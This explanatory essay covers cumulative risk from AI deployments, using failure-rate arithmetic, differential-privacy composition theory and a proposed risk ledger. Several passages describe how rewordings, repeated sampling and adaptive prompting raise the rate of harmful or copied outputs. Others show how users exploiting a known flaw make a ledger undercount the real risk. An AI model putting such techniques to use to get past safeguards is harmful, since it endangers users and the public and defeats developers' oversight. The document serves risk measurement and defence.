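# Tracking cumulative risk across many AI interactions, deployments and model versions

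## How a tiny failure rate adds up

Cumulative risk is the risk that builds up when someone repeats a slightly dangerous act many times. A driver runs very little risk on any one trip but a good deal more over forty years. AI systems involve far more repetition. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion users, according to OpenAI's *Rapidly scaling online storage to serve over 1 billion ChatGPT users* (2026). Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes how a developer may test a model on thousands of examples before release, while the released model may process billions of queries a day. A trick for extracting dangerous instructions could fail thousands of times in testing and still work around the millionth attempt in public use.

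Tracking cumulative risk means keeping a running total of the risk from all these uses, across products and successive model versions, so that somebody notices when the total grows too large. The arithmetic is short, but people who work with it every day still make mistakes with it.

### The formulas

The *per-interaction failure probability*, p, is the chance that one interaction, drawn from a stated population of uses, produces a defined failure. *Exposure*, n, is the number of interactions in which the failure could occur (for a machine that runs continuously, it can be operating time instead). Their product, np, is the *expected count*, the average number of failures over that exposure.

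*Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure over the exposure. One interaction goes well with probability 1 − p. If the interactions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, then all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p when p is tiny. Under this approximation, the cumulative risk depends only on the product np. A one-in-a-thousand risk taken a thousand times and a one-in-a-billion risk taken a billion times both give about a 63% chance of at least one failure.

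The expected number of harmful outputs is easy to confuse with the aggregate risk, which is the probability of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. A footnote approximates the probability of at least one as np, the number of queries times the chance per query, which is 1. That product is the expected count. The probability of at least one harmful output on a given day is 63%. The other 37% of days would have none, and days with more than one bring the average up to 1. The expected count approximates the aggregate risk well only when it is far below 1.

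The slip doesn't affect their main point, which their experiment supports. They gave 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. With random sampling and 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

The formula for aggregate risk assumes that failures are independent. Even when they are not, the chance of at least one failure never exceeds the sum of the individual chances, a rule called the *union bound*. The sum counts any outcome with two failures twice, so it can be too high but never too low. For n interactions with the same failure probability p, the sum is np. If p varies, the sum is the total of the individual probabilities. In both cases it equals the expected number of failures, so that number is also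 an upper bound on aggregate risk, though an uninformative one once it exceeds 1. The true risk can be far below this bound when failures share a cause and occur in clusters.

The expected count doesn't require independent failures either, because averages add up whether or not the failures are linked. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, multiplies query volume by an estimated failure rate in the same way but cautions that the formula assumes independent events, an assumption the average doesn't need. The formula does require a failure rate p that fits the actual traffic.

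### A worked example

A hypothetical assistant handles 100 million interactions a day and gets a new model version every 60 days. In each interaction, it has a 1 in a million chance of a moderate failure, such as making one user ill by answering a question about a medicine wrongly. It also has a 1 in 100 billion chance per interaction of a severe failure, such as giving somebody practical help that lets them attack a crowd.

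| Period | Interactions | Moderate failures expected | Severe failures expected | Chance of at least one severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 100 million | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| One version (60 days) | 6 billion | 6,000 | 0.06 | about 6% |
| One year | 36.5 billion | 36,500 | 0.365 | about 31% |

For the moderate failure, aggregate risk is useless as a guide because at least one failure is almost certain every day. The chance of a day without one is e^(−100), which has 43 zeros after the decimal point. The developer can learn more from the daily count. If the failures are independent, the count will be between about 80 and 120 on most days, and a count of 200 would mean that something had changed.

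The severe failure calls for the opposite treatment. A team that reviewed the assistant one day at a time would see a 0.1% risk each day and might never find a reason to stop. That risk accumulates to about 6% over the life of one version, 31% over a year, and 97% over ten years at the same daily risk. The union bound, which does not require independence, gives an upper limit of 36.5% for the year. To hold the yearly chance of a severe failure to 1%, the developer would need a per-interaction probability of about 1 in 3.6 trillion, about 36 times lower than the current one.

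The volume in the example is realistic, and published failure rates can be much higher than the invented ones. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used a language model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from December 2025. They found severe "reality distortion potential", which covers cases such as the assistant confirming a user's delusion, in 0.076% of them. At 100 million conversations a day, which they call a conservative assumption for a chatbot, that rate gives roughly 76,000 such conversations daily, 760 times the number of moderate failures in the example. The rating marks conversations that could mislead a user, while signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%. Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actual harm as a likely lower bound, because people who come to regret following the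 assistant's guidance may never return to say so.

### One user, all users, one catastrophe

A developer can report the risk to one user, the expected number of people harmed, or the chance of a single catastrophe. A low value for one does not mean the others are low.

Suppose each user of the invented assistant has five interactions a day, or 1,825 a year. The assistant then has 20 million users, each with about a 0.18% chance, or 1 in 550, of experiencing a moderate failure in a given year. Many people would accept that risk in exchange for a useful tool, but a health service that had to treat all 36,500 cases each year might not.

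Suppose a severe failure injures 10,000 people, most of whom have never used the assistant. The expected number of injuries from severe failures is then 3,650 a year, a tenth of the toll from moderate failures. Spread over eight billion people, that is a risk of less than one in two million per person per year. There is still a 31% chance of a catastrophe within the year, even though both numbers make severe failures look like the smaller problem.

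Totals can also hide high risks to individuals. Suppose ten users each have 1,000 interactions a year on something the assistant handles badly, with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per interaction. Together they add only one expected failure to the 36,500, too small a change to notice, but each of them faces a yearly risk of nearly 10%. Real rates also vary by topic. Sharma and colleagues rated about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle as having moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% in software development.

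American rules for rocket launches address this problem with separate limits. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria* cap the collective risk to the general public at 0.0001 expected casualties per launch, and the risk to any one member of the public at one in a million per launch. Operators must also protect people outside controlled areas against high-consequence events, which the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), describes as incidents that could involve multiple casualties, massive toxic exposures or extensive damage, among other things. One way to comply is to show that any reasonably foreseeable failure would, if it happened, cause no more than 0.001 casualties on average, a test that deliberately excludes the probability of the failure. An operator with a very reliable rocket could therefore satisfy both caps and still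 exceed this figure if a breakup would scatter debris over a city. It would then have to rely on a system for aborting the flight, or on reliability that the regulator accepts as demonstrated. However, all of these limits apply to individual launches, and the criteria set no limit on the total risk from a year's launches, which a developer of the invented assistant would need.

### What counts as a failure, and per what

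Every number so far depends on what counts as a failure. Broadwater gave a set of models 90 prompts based on a safety benchmark, running each prompt 100 times. When only harmful answers counted, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B failed 1,262 times per 100,000 responses. The figure rose to 1,715 when Broadwater also counted cases where the model should have refused but didn't, and to 7,821 when gibberish counted too. Google's Gemma 3N was 2.5 to 11 times worse than GPT-OSS, depending on the definition.

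The severity threshold matters at least as much. In a post about the study of Claude conversations, Anthropic reports severe reality distortion potential in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, moderate in 1 in 245 and mild in 1 in 60. At 100 million conversations a day, counting all three grades would give over two million cases a day, compared with the 76,000 severe cases that Sharma and colleagues report.

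The failure rate p is also defined over a particular set of uses. When Angell and colleagues asked the model Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer at just under one in a million. For the worst of 25 rewordings with much the same meaning, the estimate was 19%. A single p for a whole assistant is therefore an average over a mix of requests, and it can change a lot when users change how they ask, even if the model stays the same.

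A failure rate also depends on the unit used to count failures. A developer can count them per response, per conversation, per user-week (one user's activity over one week) or per task that an AI agent carries out. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates in two units for signs of distress among users, which are not model failures but show the effect. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in about 0.07% of users active in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. For emotional reliance on ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% and 0.03%. The figures for suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are harder to compare because the definition changes along with the unit. The first covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the second also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

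Each user of the invented assistant has five interactions a day, or 35 a week, so by the union bound their chance of a moderate failure in a week is at most 35 in a million, or about 1 in 29,000. Across 20 million users, that allows up to 700 affected people a week. This equals the weekly total of 100 failures a day, but only if every failure falls on a different user. If each affected user has five failures, the same 700 failures affect only 140 people.

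OpenAI's figures may reflect this kind of bunching. If its users also sent 35 messages a week, as assumed in the example, signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages could affect as many as 0.35% of users, five times the share OpenAI reports.

Some failures exist only at a larger scale than a single response, so multiplying a per-response failure rate does not always give the rate per conversation or per user. Sharma and colleagues describe users who obtained word-for-word scripts for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and a reviewer who read any one of those replies might find nothing wrong with it. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time. An agent can also do damage through a long series of steps, each of which would pass inspection. Adding up per-response probabilities gives no upper bound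 on these failures, because the sum does not include them. The developer has to define and measure them per conversation, per user or per task.

To use such totals in its decisions, a developer would have to record at least the definition of each failure, the unit, the population of uses, the exposure so far, and an estimate of p for every model version, with some measure of how far to trust it. It would also need a limit on the total and a rule for what happens as the total approaches it. One precedent is privacy accounting under differential privacy, which guarantees a limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. Data holders add up the privacy loss from successive releases and can stop before it passes a preset total. Another precedent is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which engineers of nuclear plants and other hazardous systems estimate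 how often accidents will occur by modelling the sequences of events that lead to them.

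## How differential privacy keeps a running total

Statistical agencies faced the problem of accumulated risk long before AI developers did. Each total in a published table rules out some of the records that could lie behind it, and enough totals can leave only one possibility, even if the table seems to reveal nothing about any one person. *Data Protection's Composition Problem* (Fluitt, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a puzzle. A man tells a census taker that the ages of his three daughters multiply to 36 and add up to 13, and that he has to take the oldest to her piano lesson. Eight sets of ages multiply to 36, but only two of them add up to 13 (1, 6 and 6, or 2, 2 and 9), and only 2, 2 and 9 has a single oldest child.

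Using only the tables that the Census Bureau had published from the 2010 United States census, researchers reconstructed the sex, age, race, ethnicity and home block of 46% of the population exactly. They then used commercial databases to attach identities to 138 million of the reconstructed records, and confirmed that 52 million of these matches, or 17% of the population, were correct. The Bureau's previous test of this kind had put that share at 0.0038%.

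Fluitt and colleagues call a property *composable* if there is a method for working out the whole from the parts. Price is composable, so four $50 chairs and a $200 table cost $400. Floor area isn't, because furniture that covers 54 square feet may still not fit into a 70-square-foot bedroom. Many older privacy methods aren't composable either. For example, k-anonymity makes each person in a release look the same as at least k − 1 others, but two releases that each hide people in groups of 100 can, when combined, fail to hide them even in pairs. Differential privacy is more like price, because its inventors built composition into it from the start.

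### The guarantee

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) describes an employer that pays for its staff's health care and can see how many of them are having cancer treatment. Suppose the count is 12 on Monday and 13 on Tuesday, and the only change is one new hire. Neither count is sensitive by itself, but the employer can infer from the two together that the new hire is having cancer treatment.

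As a remedy, the insurer adds random noise to the count before releasing it. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. If the distribution has a scale of 10, errors of 10 or 15 in either direction are common, and a published figure of 20 could easily come from a true count of 12 or 13. That figure is only 1.105 times as likely if the true count is 13 as it is if the true count is 12, so an employer that had thought the two counts equally likely would now be 52.5% sure of 13.

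Differential privacy turns this into a general guarantee. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) bounds the privacy loss. In the example, ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, and e^0.1 is the 1.105 above. The amount of noise needed depends on *sensitivity*, the most that an answer can change when one person's data changes, which is 1 for a count. Laplace noise with a scale of sensitivity divided by ε gives exactly the guarantee ε, so an insurer that wants an ε of 0.1 for a count sets the scale to 10. The insurer knows this bound before it publishes anything, and the bound holds whatever the records contain and whatever else the employer has found out. An AI developer, by contrast, has to estimate its failure rates.

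Delta (δ) is loosely the probability that the privacy loss exceeds the bound ε. Keeping the loss within ε except with probability δ is enough to satisfy the definition, but a procedure can satisfy it without quite doing so. The definition also allows the rare failure to be severe. A procedure that published somebody's full record with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy it even with ε at zero. Steinke therefore suggests keeping δ to one in a million or less, while ε can be around 1.

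### Adding up the losses

Noise that hides a person in one release protects them less as releases accumulate. If the employer could request the same count 100 times, with fresh noise each time, it could average the answers, and the standard deviation of the error would fall from about 14 to 1.4. After 10,000 requests it would be 0.14, small enough for the employer to tell a count of 12 from 13 with near certainty.

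Under differential privacy, each release multiplies the odds between two datasets by at most e^ε. If the releases use independent noise, these factors multiply, so two releases can shift the odds by a factor of at most e^(ε₁) · e^(ε₂) = e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The epsilons of successive releases therefore add up, and so do the deltas, a rule called *sequential composition* or basic composition. For example, a hundred counts released at ε = 0.1 each have a total epsilon of at most 10.

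When each release covers a separate set of people, the total is the largest single epsilon rather than the sum, because nobody's data enters more than one release. This is called *parallel composition*. An insurer could publish a count at an epsilon of 0.1 for each of 50 offices, and the total would still be 0.1, provided that every employee belongs to only one office.

*Group privacy* extends the guarantee from one person to several. When δ is zero, a group of k people has a guarantee of kε, so a family of four on the health plan has 0.4 if each member has 0.1. The same rule converts a guarantee for each interaction into one for each user. If the developer of the invented assistant publishes statistics that protect each interaction at ε = 0.1, a user with 35 interactions a week has a weaker guarantee of 3.5 for the week. The conversion is more complicated when δ is above zero.

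Under the last of the basic rules, *post-processing*, anything computed from a release without going back to the original data adds nothing to the loss. The employer can plot the noisy count, feed it into a model or compare it with the staff list, and the guarantee stays the same. The insurer therefore has to record only what it releases, not how it is used afterwards.

### Why 100 losses of 0.1 can come to less than 10

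Simple addition gives the best possible bound if δ has to stay at zero. A data holder that accepts a small failure probability can do better. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, give the standard form of this result, *advanced composition*. For k releases that each satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the total epsilon is

ε · √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + k · ε(e^ε − 1),

and the total failure term is kδ + δ′. The data holder chooses δ′, and a smaller choice makes the total epsilon larger.

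For 100 queries with ε = 0.1, δ = 0 and δ′ = 0.00001, the square-root part is 0.1 × √(200 × 11.51), or 4.80, and the other part is 100 × 0.1 × 0.105, or 1.05. The total is 5.85, compared with 10 from adding up the ε values, but the guarantee now has a failure term of one in 100,000. Steinke proves a tighter version in which the second part is kε²/2, or 0.50, which lowers the total to 5.30.

| Queries at ε = 0.1 | Simple addition | Advanced composition | Steinke's version |
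|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 | 20.2 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 153 | 98 |

With few queries, the advanced formula gives a worse bound than addition. At these settings it starts to win at the 29th query.

The square root arises because random losses tend to cancel. The privacy loss of a particular result is the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probability under one dataset and its probability under the other. Suppose the true count is 13 and the employer is trying to tell it from 12. A published figure of 20 gives a loss of +0.1 because it is more likely if the count is 13, while a figure of 5 gives a loss of −0.1 because it is more likely if the count is 12. Simple addition allows for all 100 losses being +0.1, which would require all 100 noise draws to fall on the same side of zero. The chance of this is 2^(−100), less than one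 in 10^30.

On average the losses are much smaller. The probabilities of all results add up to 1 under either dataset, so if some results are likelier under the true dataset, others must be less likely. Steinke shows that the average loss is therefore at most ε²/2, which is 0.005 here, or 0.5 for a hundred losses. The total varies around that average, but its spread grows slowly. The variances of independent losses add up, and each is at most ε², so the standard deviation of the total is at most ε√k, or 1. The factor √(2 ln(1/δ′)), which is 4.8 in the example, is the number of standard deviations that the data holder has to allow for. Adding 4.8 standard deviations to the average of 0.5 gives 5.30. The older formula gives 5.85 because it uses a cruder estimate of the average loss, about twice as large.

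The average part grows in proportion to k and eventually makes up most of the total. At 10,000 queries, it accounts for 105 of the 153. The cancellation also requires fresh, independent randomness in every release, which the insurer can guarantee because it draws the noise itself.

### Choosing each query after seeing the last answer

An analyst who sees a high count for the whole company may want to look at one office next. The composition theorems above allow this, and their bounds stay the same even if each question depends on earlier answers. But Rogers and colleagues pointed out that the theorems require the data holder to fix the number of questions and the epsilon of each before the first query. Few analysts can work like that, because they stop when they have found what they were looking for or spend more of the budget on a promising lead.

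Rogers and colleagues show that letting analysts query as they like, then putting the epsilons they actually used into the advanced composition formula, can give a false total. The formula bounds the loss after a set number of queries, and fails with probability at most δ′ at that point. But the running loss rises and falls, so an analyst who can stop at any moment has many chances to stop at a peak. Their proof constructs an analyst who knows the two candidate datasets, tallies the loss so far, and stops as soon as the tally passes a bound like the formula's. Simply adding the epsilons avoids this problem because it assumes the worst possible loss at every step, so the total holds whenever the analyst stops.

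Rogers and colleagues defined two tools to make the advanced kind of bound rigorous. A *privacy filter* has a preset limit on the total loss. Before each query, it checks the epsilons and deltas so far together with those of the proposed query, and it halts the process if the query would exceed the limit. If the limit is 1 and earlier queries have used 0.9, a filter based on simple addition allows a query at 0.1 but blocks one at 0.2. A *privacy odometer* has no preset limit and reports an upper bound on the loss so far after every query. These bounds must all hold at once, except with a small probability.

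An odometer is harder to design than a filter because it has to be right wherever the analyst might choose to stop, rather than at one limit. Rogers and colleagues proved that for some settings no odometer can match the best filters, but the gap is small. Their own odometer's bound is looser by a factor of at most about √(log log n) for a dataset of n people, and that expression is only 1.7 for a billion people.

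The first filters for advanced composition also gave looser bounds than the fixed-in-advance theorem, enough to make them unattractive in practice. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, closed that gap. Their filter keeps a running sum of the squares of the epsilons and stops the analyst before

√(2 ln(1/δ) · Σε²) + ½ · Σε²

passes the preset total. This is the same expression as Steinke's, so the freedom to choose epsilons along the way costs nothing. With a limit of 5.3 and the δ′ of the example, the squares may add up to 1. The analyst can spend that on 100 queries at 0.1, on 25 queries at 0.2, or on 60 at 0.1 followed by 10 at 0.2, and need not decide which until the answers come in. Smith and Thakurta (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy*, found an equally simple filter for a variant of the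 guarantee based on bell-curve noise, again by summing squares.

All these filters deduct the same amount from the privacy budget for a query, whatever the answer. Some answers leak less than others, so a data holder might hope to deduct less for them. In *Privacy accounting εconomics*, Hartmann, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2022) give a case where this is safe. A procedure tosses a fair coin and releases a noisy count on heads and a blank on tails. The blank reveals nothing about anyone, so the data holder can deduct nothing and run another query. Their method sets an amount for each class of answer in advance, then deducts the amount for the answer that comes up. Because earlier composition theorems had contained mistakes, they checked their proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

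An even more natural approach is to track the actual privacy loss and stop when it gets too high. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) describes a construction in which most releases leak nothing and a few leak something. An accountant who can see the answers stops at the first leak. One who sees only which procedures ran has to assume that a leak may already have happened, and must stop much earlier. The advantage of seeing the answers can be arbitrarily large. But the stopping time then depends on the answers, so it can itself leak information. Taylor and colleagues prove that a filter with no randomness of its own, relying only on the accumulated loss and the planned release rules, cannot guarantee privacy for every process and still let through even a minimal amount of output.

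### From one dataset to a whole organisation

A data holder can use the theorems to add up guarantees stated in the same terms. But according to *DPolicy* (Küchler, Viand and colleagues, 2025), most organisations set and report a guarantee for each release separately, and the resulting guarantees often cannot be added.

One obstacle is the *privacy unit*, the thing whose presence or absence the guarantee hides. It may be everything a person has ever done on a service, one month of that activity, or a single record. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes one set of statistics on who views its pages and another on who edits them. The two sets define a user differently, cover different time scales and group countries differently, so adding their guarantees together gives a total that doesn't apply to any particular unit. The developer of the invented assistant would have the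 same problem if it protected a user's whole week in its published statistics but only single conversations in its training data. It could use group privacy to convert the guarantee for single conversations into one for a whole week, but the resulting bound on privacy loss would be enormous for a heavy user. Apple publishes one document that lists all its uses of differential privacy, but Küchler and colleagues note that readers have to work out the combined effect from the individual parameters.

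Guarantees for narrow units also rest on assumptions that the headline number does not reflect. A guarantee that covers one month of a person's activity protects that person over a year only if nobody can link the months. Releases on different subjects can also reveal more together than they do separately. Suppose an attacker knows that someone's data was used to train either both of two models or neither. An attack on each model alone leaves the attacker 75% sure that the data was used, or odds of 3 to 1. Together, the two attacks give odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, which an organisation would miss if it reviewed each model separately.

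Even if all the units match and the assumptions hold, the sum may be too large to guarantee much privacy. Küchler and colleagues put the limit for a meaningful guarantee at an epsilon of about 7 against the strongest attacker the theory considers. At that level, the attacker's odds can shift by a factor of nearly 1,100, enough to turn an even guess into 99.9% certainty. The 100 queries in the earlier example come close to this limit. Advanced composition cuts their total epsilon from 10 to 5.85, which still allows a factor of about 350.

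DPolicy, a system by Küchler and colleagues, replaces the single global limit with many limits that apply at once. Each limit is a rule with a *scope* (which releases it covers), a *context* (what it assumes about how people will use those releases) and a budget for a stated privacy unit. A release is allowed only if it stays within the budget of every rule that covers it, so DPolicy in effect runs a separate privacy filter for each rule.

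One example policy in DPolicy limits the total epsilon of all releases to 10 per user, which would be a weak guarantee on its own. The policy also sets a limit of 3 for all releases that use the same high-risk attribute, such as a diagnosis held by a health insurer, and 7 for those that use the same low-risk one. Because a list of prescriptions can reveal a diagnosis, DPolicy also lets the organisation group attributes into categories. Each category has a tight budget for its members and looser budgets that also cover attributes strongly or weakly connected to it. Attribute limits guard against a known weakness in synthetic data software, which picks attributes to measure over many rounds and can use most of its budget on one of them without anybody noticing.

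DPolicy uses contexts because people accept different epsilons for different jobs. A count may need less than 1, while training a model on private data usually takes far more, and the best known attacks on models do less damage than the theory allows when the attacker can only query the model from outside. A strict budget covering everything would block such models, so DPolicy applies the strict budget to ordinary releases alone and a lenient one, ten times as large in the example, to ordinary releases and models together. Both are needed, because the strict budget doesn't limit models and the lenient one alone would allow ordinary releases too much.

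Adding context quickly multiplies the number of rules. With two kinds of context that have two settings each, 50 basic rules become 200. The software generates the rules from a short list of policies and discards any rule that another already implies.

DPolicy improves on separate guarantees, mainly because it forces somebody to write the assumptions down. An administrator still decides which attributes belong together and how much extra budget a model gets, and if those judgements are wrong, the limits DPolicy enforces will protect less than they appear to. DPolicy also does not reduce the overall total, as Küchler and colleagues acknowledge. It shows how that total is distributed and limits how much of it can fall on one sensitive fact.

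### The argument over epsilon

Each budget in such a system needs a value, called epsilon, and for years critics saw the choice of that value as the weak point of differential privacy. In *Differential Privacy at Risk*, Dandekar, Basu and Bressan (2019) found epsilon too abstract for a business to use. They proposed a cost model that links epsilon to the compensation a company would expect to pay after a data breach, so that the company could choose the value with the lowest expected cost.

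Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, argues that it is no longer fair to criticise differential privacy because epsilon is hard to set, and that this criticism does harm by pushing organisations towards methods that only look simpler. Removing names from a dataset, for example, requires no epsilon, but birth date, sex and ZIP code were enough to single out 87.1% of respondents in the 1990 US census. In Cyffers's view, privacy risk is hard to judge under any method, and differential privacy makes that difficulty visible. Cyffers compares epsilon to a classifier's accuracy. Most users could not say what accuracy a task requires and leave that to experts, but people still measure accuracy.

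There are also more ways to interpret an epsilon than there used to be. Researchers can attack a system and compare their success with the theoretical limit. The definition of differential privacy also limits how well any test can tell whether a person's data is in a dataset. If δ is zero and the test wrongly flags 5% of the people who are absent, it can correctly flag at most 5.5% of those who are present at ε = 0.1, 13.6% at ε = 1, and 99.7% at ε = 5.85.

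Epsilon is easy to interpret for very simple procedures. In randomised response, a survey method from 1965, people toss coins to decide whether to answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully (with probability 75%) or falsely. Its epsilon is ln 3, or about 1.1. Cyffers applies the same epsilon to a question with 3,790 possible answers, the number of available emoji, and the method then returns a wrong answer 99.92% of the time. Getting truthful answers 75% of the time would require an epsilon of 9.33, which many researchers would reject immediately.

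Cyffers uses the emoji example to show that a large epsilon can be less alarming than it looks, and that researchers who compete to report small ones may be pursuing the wrong goal. This seems to contradict Küchler and colleagues, who regard anything above about 7 as close to meaningless. The two views can be reconciled because the risk depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker who has no idea which emoji a person chose will be 75% sure after seeing the answer, as in the yes-or-no survey, but one who had already narrowed it down to two, and then sees one of them come up, will be 99.99% sure. Both results are possible at an epsilon of 9.33, so a data holder has to decide which attacker to plan for before it can judge whether that is too high. Cyffers is right that any other method of protection would require the same decision. The composition theorems don't settle it, and data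 holders are usually under pressure to accept a larger epsilon because differential privacy reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, Cyffers cites an accuracy of about 90% without differential privacy and 39.2% with it, at an epsilon of 8.

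## Which privacy rules hold for failures

A developer who wanted to copy privacy accounting could keep a *risk ledger*, a running record of risk charged against a *risk budget*, which is a preset limit on total risk over a stated scope and period. The developer would charge an amount for each interaction, add up the charges, and stop or slow down as the total neared the limit. The case for such a ledger needs five premises, all of which hold for a privacy budget:

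1. Every interaction has a known upper limit on its risk.
2. The limits add up to a limit on the total.
3. The total stays valid when later choices depend on earlier results.
4. Nothing that happens later can make a past interaction worse.
5. Past interactions use up the budget and leave less for future ones.

Failure probabilities add up, even when later choices depend on earlier results. The other three premises hold for some failures but not others, so a developer who assumed they always hold would get wrong totals.

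### Failures add up like delta

A failure probability resembles delta rather than epsilon. Every release uses up some epsilon, whereas delta allows for rare breakdowns of the privacy guarantee, and a severe failure in one interaction out of 100 billion is a similarly rare event.

The privacy and aggregate risk formulas match exactly in one case, the earlier procedure that publishes somebody's full record with probability δ and has an epsilon of zero. If a data holder runs it k times, the record gets out at least once with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^k, which is the formula for aggregate risk with δ in place of p. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) derived the exact limit on how far privacy can degrade over k releases, which reduces to this expression when epsilon is zero. They also constructed procedures that reach the limit, so no theorem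 can prove a lower one.

Advanced composition therefore does not lower the total risk of failure. Suppose that each of the 10,000 queries in the earlier table also has a delta of one in a million. Advanced composition cuts the total epsilon from 1,000 to 153, but the total delta is still 1%, plus a small amount that advanced composition adds. If the developer of the invented assistant applied the square root to severe failures anyway, it would multiply 1 in 100 billion by about 191,000, the square root of 36.5 billion. It would then estimate the year's risk at 1 in 520,000, when the actual risk is 31%.

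Unlike privacy losses, which partly cancel, failures only accumulate. Each interaction either adds one to the count or leaves it unchanged. For example, a million good answers about medicines don't undo the harm to a user who got a bad one.

If interactions are independent, the spread of a failure count around its average does grow with the square root of the number of interactions. Each interaction adds p(1 − p) to the variance, which is almost exactly p when p is tiny, so n interactions give a variance of about np and a standard deviation of about √(np). The assistant's 36,500 expected moderate failures a year therefore have a standard deviation of about 191, and the count would fall between roughly 36,100 and 36,900 in 95% of years.

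This is the same square root as in advanced composition, where it applies to most of the total. In the earlier example of 100 queries, the allowance for scatter made up 4.8 of the total of 5.3. Here the square root applies to very little of the total. For moderate failures, the average is 36,500, and 4.8 standard deviations add only 917, or 2.5%.

### When later choices depend on earlier results

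Users and developers decide what to do as they go, so users repeat what worked before, and a developer may launch a feature after a good month or withdraw one after a bad month. Choosing this way complicated advanced composition but not simple addition. *DDUO* (2021), which describes a tool for tracking privacy loss as a program runs, notes that simple addition carries no penalty for choosing the parameters along the way.

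The same is true of failures, and the proof is short. Let qᵢ be the probability that interaction i fails, given everything that has happened before it. Since qᵢ depends on that history, nobody knows at the start of the year what it will be. Suppose, however, that the developer runs the service so that q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + … can never exceed B, whatever happens. (An interaction that never takes place counts as zero.)

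Seen from the start of the year, the probability that interaction i fails is the average of qᵢ over all the histories that could lead up to it, written E[qᵢ]. By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of these averages. The sum of the averages equals the average of the sums, and since no sum exceeds B, their average can't either:

P(at least one failure) ≤ Σ E[qᵢ] = E[Σ qᵢ] ≤ B.

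Say the developer has a budget of 1% for the risk of a severe failure over a year, and ordinary use accounts for 0.4% in the first half. If the results look good, it launches a new feature that adds 0.5%. If they look bad, it offers a restricted version that adds 0.1%. The total is either 0.9% or 0.5%, so the chance of a severe failure over the year is below 1% however the developer chooses between them and however the interactions affect each other. A developer could enforce the budget with the failure equivalent of a privacy filter.

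*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to limit the probability that a self-improving AI system ever adopts a change that is not an improvement. The decisions don't have to be independent, but the limit on each one has to be valid given the history up to that point. The paper also requires the system to record each charge before the result comes in, and to keep the record through failed attempts and restarts. A failure ledger needs the same two rules, because without them a team could drop a charge after a lucky outcome or start again from zero after a crash.

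The condition about history is hard to meet because the person choosing the next question may know more than the developer. Suppose a new version has one of two flaws, with equal probability, and the developer doesn't know which. One flaw spoils 2% of answers about doses, and the other spoils 2% of answers about allergies. As far as the developer can tell, a question of either kind has a 1% chance of failure, so it charges 1%. Users who know which flaw the version has and want to exploit it will ask only the affected kind of question. Those questions fail 2% of the time, so the ledger shows half the real risk. To be safe, each charge has to allow for whatever the person choosing the next question knows.

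### Limits by design and limits by measurement

An insurer that publishes noisy counts chooses its own epsilon. It can set the total first and divide it among the counts, as Steinke explains. To release 100 counts with a total epsilon of 1, it gives each count an epsilon of 0.01.

The developer of the invented assistant can't do this, because a language model has no setting for its failure probability. The developer can retrain the model, add filters or make it refuse whole topics, but must then estimate the new probability, and the error in that estimate may be larger than the probability itself.

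Users can also change the probability of a failure, whereas no attacker can change an epsilon. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, describes an experiment by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator with a safeguard against copying. When they prompted it with the original caption of a picture from its training data, it copied the picture 0.40% of the time. A program that wrote better prompts raised this to 8.52%. When they also made repeated attempts and kept the closest match, the rate reached 77.36%, almost 200 times the original. A developer who had assumed a 0.40% risk for each request, which was correct for users who typed in captions, would have greatly underestimated the risk from anyone with the program.

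Some failures have a limit by design. An assistant with no access to email can't email a user's files to a stranger, so the developer can enter zero for that failure while the access stays off. This works only for things the assistant has no means of doing, so it can't rule out wrong answers from an assistant that answers questions about medicines.

### Harmless answers, harmful whole

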